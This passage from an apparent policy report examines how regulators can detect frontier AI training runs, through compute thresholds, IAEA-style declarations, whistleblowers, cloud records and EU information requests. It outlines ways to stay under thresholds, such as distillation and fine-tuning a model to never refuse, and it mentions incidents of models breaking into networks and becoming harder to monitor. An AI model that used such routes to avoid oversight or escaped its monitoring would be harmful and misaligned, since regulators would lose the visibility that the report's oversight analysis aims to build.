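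In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making this reporting quarterly. A company would notify the Bureau if it had carried out a covered training run or planned one within the next six months. The Bureau would then send more detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalized the rule.

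In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. It also begins late, because a developer thirty days from release has finished most of the training and its staff may have used the model for months.

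Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, nevertheless calls the outcome a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. The argument depends on what the government did outside the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to withdraw them until 1 July. Two weeks later, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of government-vetted organisations. After both episodes, a developer will hesitate to release a model without the government's agreement, whatever the order says about licences.

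The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Both episodes took place before the government finished the framework in early August, so neither shows how officials use it. The action against Anthropic also came after the model's release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes it to a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, not to a formal test. The action therefore resembles an improvised recall more than a refused licence. The OpenAI case fits the argument better because the government limited who could use a model before its general release.

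The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check how it works. Conner lists basic facts that remain unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may still share its model with foreign governments. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download.

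Legal critics disagree about what is wrong with the order. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks that it provides the framework for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. A statute could answer both criticisms by binding developers and stating the threshold, the deadline and what officials may do with the information. Without such limits, a developer cannot rule out that giving notice will lead to a demand for permission, which casts doubt on the premise that notice is a small burden.

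The designs differ on every point that decides how early officials learn of a project:

| Duty | Trigger | Content | Timing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52 | More than 10^25 FLOP, reached or foreseen | Compute estimate and method | Within two weeks of knowing | European Commission |
| New York registration (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Identity, owners, contacts | Before development, then every two years | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
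| California and New York summaries | Internal use of a frontier model by a large developer | Summary of risk assessments | Every three months, or another schedule | State offices |
| 2024 Commerce proposal (never in force) | Run above 10^26 operations, done or planned within six months | Plans, security, weights, test results | Quarterly | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2026 federal framework (voluntary) | Unpublished | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government |

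### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 4 × 10^11 parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights, on 2 × 10^13 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a standard "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the European Commission's guidelines offer a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The planned run therefore needs

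6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

With the permitted error of 30%, the true figure could be between about 3.4 × 10^25 and 6.2 × 10^25. All of that range is above the EU's threshold and below the American ones.

If the company means to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of making this estimate. With the 10,000 chips assumed earlier, the run would take about 139 days and pass 10^25 FLOP on day 29. If the duty began only then, the company could wait until day 43 to give notice, when almost a third of the training would be done.

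The training run triggers no duty in California or New York. The company would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as it plans, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. But New York counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a long period of further training could take the model over the threshold months after the main run. The 2024 Commerce proposal would not have covered the run either. Outsiders cannot tell whether the federal framework covers it.

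### How a dangerous project could stay below every threshold

The drug-discovery system described earlier, which proposed nerve agents, used a tiny fraction of the compute in this example. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biological models, but that would not have covered the system either, because the system was far too small and worked with chemical structures instead of biological sequences.

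General-purpose models can also stay below the thresholds through distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "parent". Suppose the company in the example publishes its weights, and a second company uses the model as the parent of a student with 7 × 10^10 parameters. Training the student on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company need not count the compute used to train the parent. It must count the compute used to generate private training text, but generating a trillion tokens with the parent would add only about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total of 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, so the second company need not notify the Commission, although its student may have much of the parent's ability.

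A group with less money could download the same weights and train the model a little further, perhaps on virology papers and on examples that teach it never to refuse a request. That might take 10^24 operations, about 2% of the original run. The guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original compute. The group would fall below that threshold, so the Commission would have the first company's notice of the original model but no notice of the modified version.

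Developers can also make a model more capable without training it further. Charnock and colleagues note that compute spent while a model is running can raise its effective abilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest. The guidelines also leave out exploratory research that leads to more efficient training methods. As those methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so models that would once have exceeded a fixed threshold fall below it. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation.

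A lower threshold would catch more of these projects, but also many harmless ones. In the EU, the Commission can designate individual models below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But it has to know about a model to designate it, and it may not know about small projects that nobody has to declare. A legislature could instead base the duty to declare on the subject of the research, whatever the project's size, as the rules on nuclear research do.

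### How states declare nuclear research

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Until the 1990s its inspectors concentrated on material and facilities that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force.

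Three of its provisions concern research. Under Article 2.a(i), a state must describe and give the location of its research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, even when the work involves no nuclear material. The duty covers work anywhere in the world that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others do on its behalf. Article 2.b(i) extends to private research inside the country, but only in the most sensitive fields: enriching uranium, reprocessing used fuel, and processing certain wastes that contain plutonium or other weapons-usable material. The state need only make every reasonable effort to supply this information, because it may not control the people who have it.

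Article 2.a(x) requires the state to submit its general plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research, once the appropriate national authorities have approved them. The duty covers only general plans, and it does not extend to ideas that officials have not yet approved. No AI law now in force imposes a similar duty.

The research declarations give limited advance warning. A state makes its first declaration within 180 days after its protocol takes effect, then sends an update by 15 May each year covering the previous calendar year. A project that started in January could therefore go unreported for more than 16 months. The declarations give the IAEA a record of who is working on what and where, which inspectors can compare with published papers, purchases and findings from their own visits.

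The protocol has no size threshold, so it can cover a project by two scientists with a laser. It exempts theoretical and basic scientific research, and work on medical and agricultural uses. The drafters could draw these lines because only a few ways to make weapons material are known, and each needs recognisable equipment. An AI law could copy the approach for narrow subjects, for example by requiring a declaration of any project to train a model that designs pathogens. It would work less well for general-purpose models, because the same research can improve a model's ability to debug software and to break into it.

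Another difference is that the duty falls on governments, which must collect the information from their own laboratories and take responsibility for its accuracy. Under most AI laws, developers report on themselves, without an intermediary that has its own reason to question them.

### What South Korea disclosed in 2004

South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004. In August, the government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to around 10% on average and 77% at most. Weapons designers usually want about 90%, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms of the key isotope, uranium-235, as enough for a bomb. The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge, and that it had learned of the experiments while preparing its first declaration.

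The IAEA also found that South Korean scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982 and had made about 150 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s without declaring it. In November 2004 the agency's Director General called the failures to report a matter of serious concern, but added that the quantities were not significant and there was no sign the experiments had continued. The agency's board did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

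This is good evidence that a duty to declare can reveal hidden research. The government had to survey its laboratories, and the survey found work that the government said it had not known about. The managers of a large AI company might also discover unknown projects if they had to list every project in a sensitive field and sign the list.

The South Korean case is poor evidence for requiring notice in advance, because South Korea disclosed the experiments four years after they took place. Even without the new protocol, it should have reported them under its older safeguards agreement because they used nuclear material, but it did not do so at the time.

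The duty to declare may not be the only reason South Korea disclosed the experiments. IAEA inspectors had already asked to visit the laser laboratory, and South Korea had refused. The new protocol gave them wider rights of access, so the government had reason to expect that they would soon find out for themselves. Inspectors had also detected traces of the plutonium experiment in samples in the 1990s. A duty to declare probably works best when an organisation expects someone to check.

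South Korea's government also had little to lose by exposing experiments that it said it had never approved. A company that has chosen to keep its most valuable project secret has more to lose, as does a government that ordered the secret work itself. The case does not show how often declarations are complete, because a state that left out similar research without inspectors noticing would not appear in the record.

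## Finding projects that nobody has declared

A company that wants to hide a project will not notify the regulator. The regulator must then learn about it from people who work on the project, firms that supply it, or outsiders who notice something odd.

### Employees and contractors

Employees can tell a regulator that a training run exists, what it is for and which checks managers skipped, and they often know early. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

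Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. The letter asks why OpenAI fired three researchers, reportedly after it checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages in chats with a researcher at an outside safety group. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and they deny sharing anything confidential outside the company. Whoever is right, their former colleagues will probably be more careful about whom they talk to. Employees may stand to lose money too. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

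The AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can stay anonymous, and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox through which officials can still ask them questions. These follow-up questions are useful for finding hidden projects because a first message rarely contains enough to act on.

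The tool's users had no legal protection against retaliation for the first eight months, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted at the launch. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who had reasonable grounds for their report, even if they turn out to be wrong. An employee can therefore report a project without first settling the dispute over the research exemption.

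California's SB 53 protects a much smaller group. It forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who pays for a secret training run is not covered, nor is an engineer who sets up the chips but has no safety duties. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators narrowed the group in late amendments.

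SB 53 also protects covered employees only when they report certain concerns. One is a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too narrow. The law also protects reports that a developer has broken its transparency rules, but those rules do not require anyone to declare a training run, so keeping one secret does not break them.

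SB 53 protects employees only if they take their concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with suitable authority inside the company. It would therefore not protect an engineer in San Francisco who told the EU's AI Office that the company had failed to send it a required notice.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Kwon and Casper note, but the state's general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

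No US federal statute specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Staff of listed companies may have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if their disclosure involves securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, but a secret training run would seldom involve such fraud. The main proposal to fill the gap is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. It would also cover former employees and independent contractors, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

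The bill has not advanced since the Senate referred it to a committee the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a tracker last updated in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but warn that it may not cover evaluators whom developers hire to test their models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. These evaluators see models before release, so they are among the people most likely to come across an undeclared project.

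### Complaints and expert alerts

Anyone can use the AI Office's Complaint Tool, but it covers only AI systems for which the Office alone is responsible (CADE, *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*). These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Members of the public can complain about a chatbot, but they are unlikely to know about a model that exists only inside a company.

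Downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, have their own complaints channel. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves and accepts complaints only about models already on the EU market. They could still expose a model that its developer had released without notifying the Commission. For example, a software firm might license a supposedly modest model, find that it performs like the best ones, and suspect that the developer understated its training compute. The firm would then have to identify itself in a complaint against a supplier it depends on.

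The AI Act also creates a scientific panel, which now has 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions to be classified as a model with systemic risk. The alert must give the provider's point of contact and set out the facts and reasons. After informing the European AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may use its investigative powers to assess the matter.

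Panel members might notice a published result that would have needed a far larger model than any the company has announced, or hear from colleagues that a whole research team has stopped publishing. Each of these signs is weak on its own, but specialists can judge them better than most officials. However, the panel cannot search a company, and a developer could respond to an alert about an unreleased model by claiming the research exemption.

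### Cloud contracts, chip sales and electricity

A developer without enough chips of its own has to rent them from a cloud provider. The provider knows the customer's name, the number of chips and the rental dates, usually before training starts. It can also measure power and network traffic without reading the customer's data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night and moves a lot of data between them, while the load from a chatbot rises and falls with the number of people using it.

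These measurements show the size of a computation much better than its purpose. A climate simulation can run day and night, just as AI training can. In some newer training methods, the model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results, which looks partly like serving a chatbot. Even when the provider is sure that a customer is training a model, the power use and traffic may look the same whether the model is learning to design vaccines or pathogens.

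Neither the AI Act nor the laws of California and New York require cloud providers to report a customer's training run. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, and it was still not final when President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement a year later. A California bill, SB 1047, would have made operators of large computing clusters check whether a customer buying enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill intended to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

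Chip sales records can help a regulator list the places where a large training run is possible, but they cannot show who is training what. American officials learn of some foreign sales of advanced chips through export licences, but domestic sales generally need no licence. The buyer may also rent the chips to dozens of customers.

Electricity use is even less specific evidence. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would draw 14 megawatts and use about 47 gigawatt-hours over 139 days. A large AI campus can draw hundreds of megawatts, so the run would account for only a few per cent of its load. EU law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year, but not which customer used it.

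In an open letter, The Future Society and other civil society groups call on EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about their compute (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Power and billing records could help with this. Checking a declared figure against an invoice is much easier than finding an undeclared run among thousands of customers.

Research on algorithms leaves hardly any physical trace. A team might test a new training method on 64 chips for a week. At the speed assumed earlier, the test would take about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/650 of the EU's threshold, and draw about 90 kilowatts. A university group may use even less, on a shared cluster that would be running anyway. A regulator would have to learn of such work from people or documents.

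### An undeclared run on rented chips

Suppose the company in the earlier example rents its 10,000 chips in January and estimates that the training run will take 4.8 × 10^25 operations. It intends to sell the model in Europe, so it should notify the Commission within two weeks, but it does not. Training begins on 1 March and will end in mid-July.

The cloud provider is the first outsider to know about the project, because it signs the contract in January. But it has no duty to tell a regulator, has probably promised the customer confidentiality, and may not know that the customer failed to send a notice. Neighbours and the electricity company see only a busy data centre. Downstream providers have nothing to complain about until the model is on sale. The first useful tip would therefore probably come from inside the company, perhaps from an engineer in its Paris office who uses the whistleblower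 tool on 20 March.

Officials can ask the engineer for details through the secure inbox. The number of parameters and training tokens would let them estimate the compute themselves. An invoice for 10,000 chips over 139 days would give them a separate check. That is about 33 million chip-hours, which at 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip again comes to 4.8 × 10^25 operations. The most useful document might be a sales plan that mentions European customers. Without one, the company could answer that the model is only for research and that it did not have to give notice.

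The AI Office would probably approach the company informally first, since the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". It could then send a formal request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office first sent such requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. Article 91 allows such requests only to the model's provider, so the Office could not use it to demand the cloud company's records. The tip would also give the Commission grounds to designate the model and fine the company.

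Officials would have to word their requests carefully to avoid exposing a source. If only five people had seen an invoice, quoting it would narrow the company's search for the source to those five. A broad request for every large run since January would be safer, but the company would take longer to answer it.

The same tip would be of little use to the attorney general of California or New York, because the run is below both states' thresholds.

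If the company never planned to release the model, the AI Office might have no power to demand anything. The tip would still be worth keeping, because if the company put the model on the market a year later, officials would already have evidence of when it knew the size of the training run.

### How often tips start cases

The False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. In the 2024 financial year, individuals filed 979 of these suits and the government opened 423 cases itself. About 70% of new cases therefore started with a whistleblower.

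Tips play a smaller part in exposing corporate fraud generally. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. This suggests that rewards matter, although health care also differs in other ways. Both sets of figures leave out frauds that nobody discovered.

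The AI Office's tool and SB 53 offer no reward, and many AI employees would risk losing valuable shares if they spoke. AI regulators should therefore expect fewer tips than these fraud figures might suggest. But some AI researchers care enough about safety to speak without payment. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish yearly summaries of covered employees' reports, which should provide some of the first figures for AI.

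### Trade secrets, false reports and customers' privacy

Companies object that tips give away trade secrets, and a hidden training run may well be one. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official in order to report a suspected violation of law. But it mentions only federal, state and local officials, not foreign ones, and a dangerous project may be legal. The EU's Whistleblower Directive similarly protects people who needed to reveal a secret to report a breach. Both laws protect people much less if they go to a journalist or a safety group, so companies that want to keep their secrets have reason to make the official channels easy to use.

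A rival or a resentful former employee could also send false reports, and anonymity makes that easier. The number of tips can itself be a burden. The SEC received about 25,000 in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. The Whistleblower Directive requires penalties for knowingly false reports, but officials cannot punish an unidentified sender. A better safeguard is to treat a tip only as a reason to ask questions. An innocent company then spends some time answering a letter, but its reputation is not harmed if the regulator keeps the inquiry confidential.

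Reporting by cloud providers raises a privacy objection, since they could end up informing on their own customers. Legislators could meet much of this objection by setting a high threshold for reporting. A thousand chips running for 30 days perform about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and very few ordinary customers rent that many for that long. The provider could report the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates without looking at the customer's data. A developer could stay below the reporting threshold by dividing its work among several providers, but lowering the threshold to prevent this would bring in more hospitals, film studios and weather services. Some cloud providers, such as Google, also compete with their customers in AI, so it would be better for the regulator, rather than the provider, to ask customers what the chips are for.

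## Demanding documents and research plans from companies

Officials may learn from a notice or a tip that a project exists, but they usually have to ask the company what the project is for and how risky it is. The formal way to ask is an information request, and its force depends on what can happen to a company that does not answer.

EU competition law gives the European Commission two ways to request information from companies. A company may leave a simple request unanswered, but the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading reply. A binding decision obliges the company to reply, and the Commission can also fine it for not replying. A company that objects to a decision has to go to court itself, and must comply in the meantime unless the judges suspend the decision.

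An American agency cannot itself punish a company for refusing a subpoena. It has to ask a judge to order the company to comply, and a company that defies the order is in contempt. This gives the company a hearing before it risks a penalty, but it delays the regulator.

### Article 91 step by step

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request information from providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers could decline these requests until August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had warned that requests would "become mandatory" from that month (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

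The AI Office may, but need not, begin with a "structured dialogue". Since August 2025, it has also held less formal technical compliance dialogues, which it prefers to using formal powers. The European Commission plans to use its powers where these talks "are not sufficient". Talks are quick, and engineers may speak more freely in them than lawyers would on paper. But Article 91 attaches its warning about fines to formal requests, so a company probably risks less by answering vaguely in a meeting.

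The Commission may request the documentation that the Act already requires and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, according to the article's text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website. For every general-purpose model, the required documentation includes a technical description of how the provider trained and tested it. For models with systemic risk, it also includes evaluations, risk assessments, incident records and security measures.

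The second category is much broader. Orrick's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide for AI companies, warns that under a similar power in competition cases, companies can have to hand over hundreds of thousands of documents, including every draft. Investigators value drafts because they may show what a company really intended. For instance, an early draft of a research plan might include four weeks of safety tests that the final version leaves out.

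The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf. The panel must give its reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for its work.

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's authorised representatives or its lawyers may reply, but the company remains responsible for errors.

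The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural details. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In April, the industry association CCIA Europe (2026) had told the Commission that the draft needed "significant improvements". The final rules set no minimum time for answering an information request. The Commission must take the company's interests into account, and may extend the deadline if the company gives good reasons before it expires.

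Companies send their documents electronically, and under the rules a file counts as received only when the Commission acknowledges it. A file that contains malware does not count as received. This could cause trouble with the records officials most want to see, since the logs of a model that broke into a network may contain working attack code. The Commission must tell the sender what is wrong and allow time to fix it, so the two sides would probably agree on a safe way to transfer such files.

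### Fines for silence and false answers

Under Article 101, a provider can be fined if it intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request, but that figure comes from Article 99, which covers false answers to national authorities. The difference is large for a company like Alphabet, for which Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion.

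The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Such a company might still be training a frontier model with investors' money. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the run of 33 million chip-hours in the earlier example would cost about $67 million, several times the maximum fine. A start-up that feared what its documents would show could treat the fine as a business expense. Competition law deals with this by adding daily penalties until the company answers, but Article 101, as adopted in 2024, does not include them.

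The Act is also unclear about what happens when a company does not reply. Article 91 states that the provider "shall supply" the information, which suggests that every request is binding. But the AI Office called its first letters a "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a two-step process in which a company that ignores one request receives a second and risks a fine if it ignores that too. If the Office keeps doing this, a company that sends an incomplete answer may risk a fine sooner than one that sends nothing.

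Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond (*Article 101*). The company has at least 21 days to respond, and its response can be no longer than 50 pages, not counting annexes. If the company appeals the fine, the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each information request restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years. If an infringement ended on 30 June 2026 and officials sent a request on 24 August, they would have until August 2031, and further requests could extend this to June 2036. The Commission can use its investigative powers without opening formal proceedings. In urgent cases, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures before proceedings begin, such as keeping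 a model off the market. A request could therefore produce the evidence for a quick intervention, although only against a company that the Act covers.

### The first requests

Sources date the first request letters differently because they describe different events. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, dates the letters to 24 August 2026. Virkkunen told Euractiv about them that week, and TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them at a press briefing on 1 September.

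The Commission sent two sets of questions. In the first, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models and buildings, including how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model. In the second, the Commission asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor the way a model is used after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients but said some advanced developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

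More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Many had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires, or had ignored informal questions. The formal requests repeated questions these companies had already seen, but added a deadline and a possible fine, which the dialogues had lacked.

The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's break-ins. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could even recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October it had demanded information about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement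 test over lab incidents* (2026).

According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This last question is the closest to research, because it concerns how models are developing and not only what went wrong.

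None of this has yet produced a public result. On 6 December officials were still assessing the replies (Stanciuc). The Commission has not published the questions or the answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything the companies had not already disclosed.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives some idea of how long an AI case might take. The Commission sent the social network X a formal request in October 2023, opened proceedings that December and fined the company in December 2025. At that pace, an AI case that opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, when the models involved would be long out of date. Christoph argues that the early platform cases led companies to take the law more seriously before any fine. That is plausible, but Christoph offers no measurements to support it.

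### What a company may withhold

Questions about an accident can lead a company to incriminate itself. In *Orkem* (1989), a case about a suspected plastics cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company hand over facts and documents, even if they help prove an infringement, but cannot make it admit the infringement. The judges allowed questions about who attended meetings and when, but struck out questions asking the company to explain the purpose of its actions.

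By this standard, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to state how many incidents they had and which organisations the models entered. They could refuse to answer "Why did you fail to assess the risk of an escape?", since any answer would admit the failure. Officials can instead ask for every risk assessment from before the test, with its date. No court has yet applied *Orkem* to the AI Act, but the judgment rests on the rights of the defence, which are a general principle of EU law. In the United States, companies have no right against self-incrimination, although their employees do.

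Legal privilege protects certain communications with lawyers. In Commission investigations, according to Orrick, it covers communications with outside lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010) the Court of Justice refused to extend it to a company's own lawyers, reasoning that an employee is not independent enough. American law does protect advice from in-house lawyers. A memo from a Californian developer's legal department about the dangers of a training run could therefore be protected from an American agency but not from the Commission.

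Developers can respond to document demands by asking an outside European law firm to direct their most sensitive risk reviews. Legal privilege would then protect the firm's advice, but sending an ordinary test report to a lawyer does not make the report privileged. Officials should therefore ask for test results, schedules and logs, which the company needs for its work whether or not a lawyer sees them.

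### American powers and proposals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has the broadest existing power to demand companies' documents. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file reports about their business, conduct and management, even if it suspects no violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to investigate just to check that a company is obeying the law, provided the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry.

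The FTC used this power in January 2024 to examine the partnerships between big technology companies and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. It also used a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena, to ask OpenAI in 2023, among many other things, how the company assessed risks before releasing a new model.

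In principle, the FTC could order a few frontier developers to describe their planned training runs. It usually sends such orders to no more than nine companies, because an order to ten or more needs approval under a law that limits government paperwork. Nine orders would still cover most of the frontier. But the FTC's job is to protect consumers and competition, and a dangerous experiment that never reaches customers may harm neither. The FTC would have a better case against a developer that broke a public promise to test its models before using them internally, because the promise could be deceptive. The attorneys general of California and New York can also issue subpoenas in their own investigations.

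The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill discussed earlier, is aimed more directly at dangerous models. Under the bill, the Department of Energy could request code, weights and data (PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Companies that didn't comply would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, and the programme would start within 90 days of enactment (LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). A daily penalty deters delay much better than a single fine, since a company that held out for a year would owe at least $365 million.

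The bill text published by the U.S. Congress defines a developer as someone who "designs, codes, produces" an advanced system, among other activities. The word "designs" suggests that a company might be covered before it has finished training a model. However, code, weights and data all describe a model that already exists, at least in part, so officials could find it harder to demand the plan for the next model. The bill has not left the committee that received it in September 2025. A wider draft from Senator Blackburn's office includes a title on AI risk, whose provisions for compulsory participation, penalties and an evaluation programme match those in the bill.

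Two more proposals emerged in September 2026. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported a Senate measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board. How much the board could learn would depend on whether it could compel evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can issue subpoenas, but the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to study major hacking incidents, could not and had to rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

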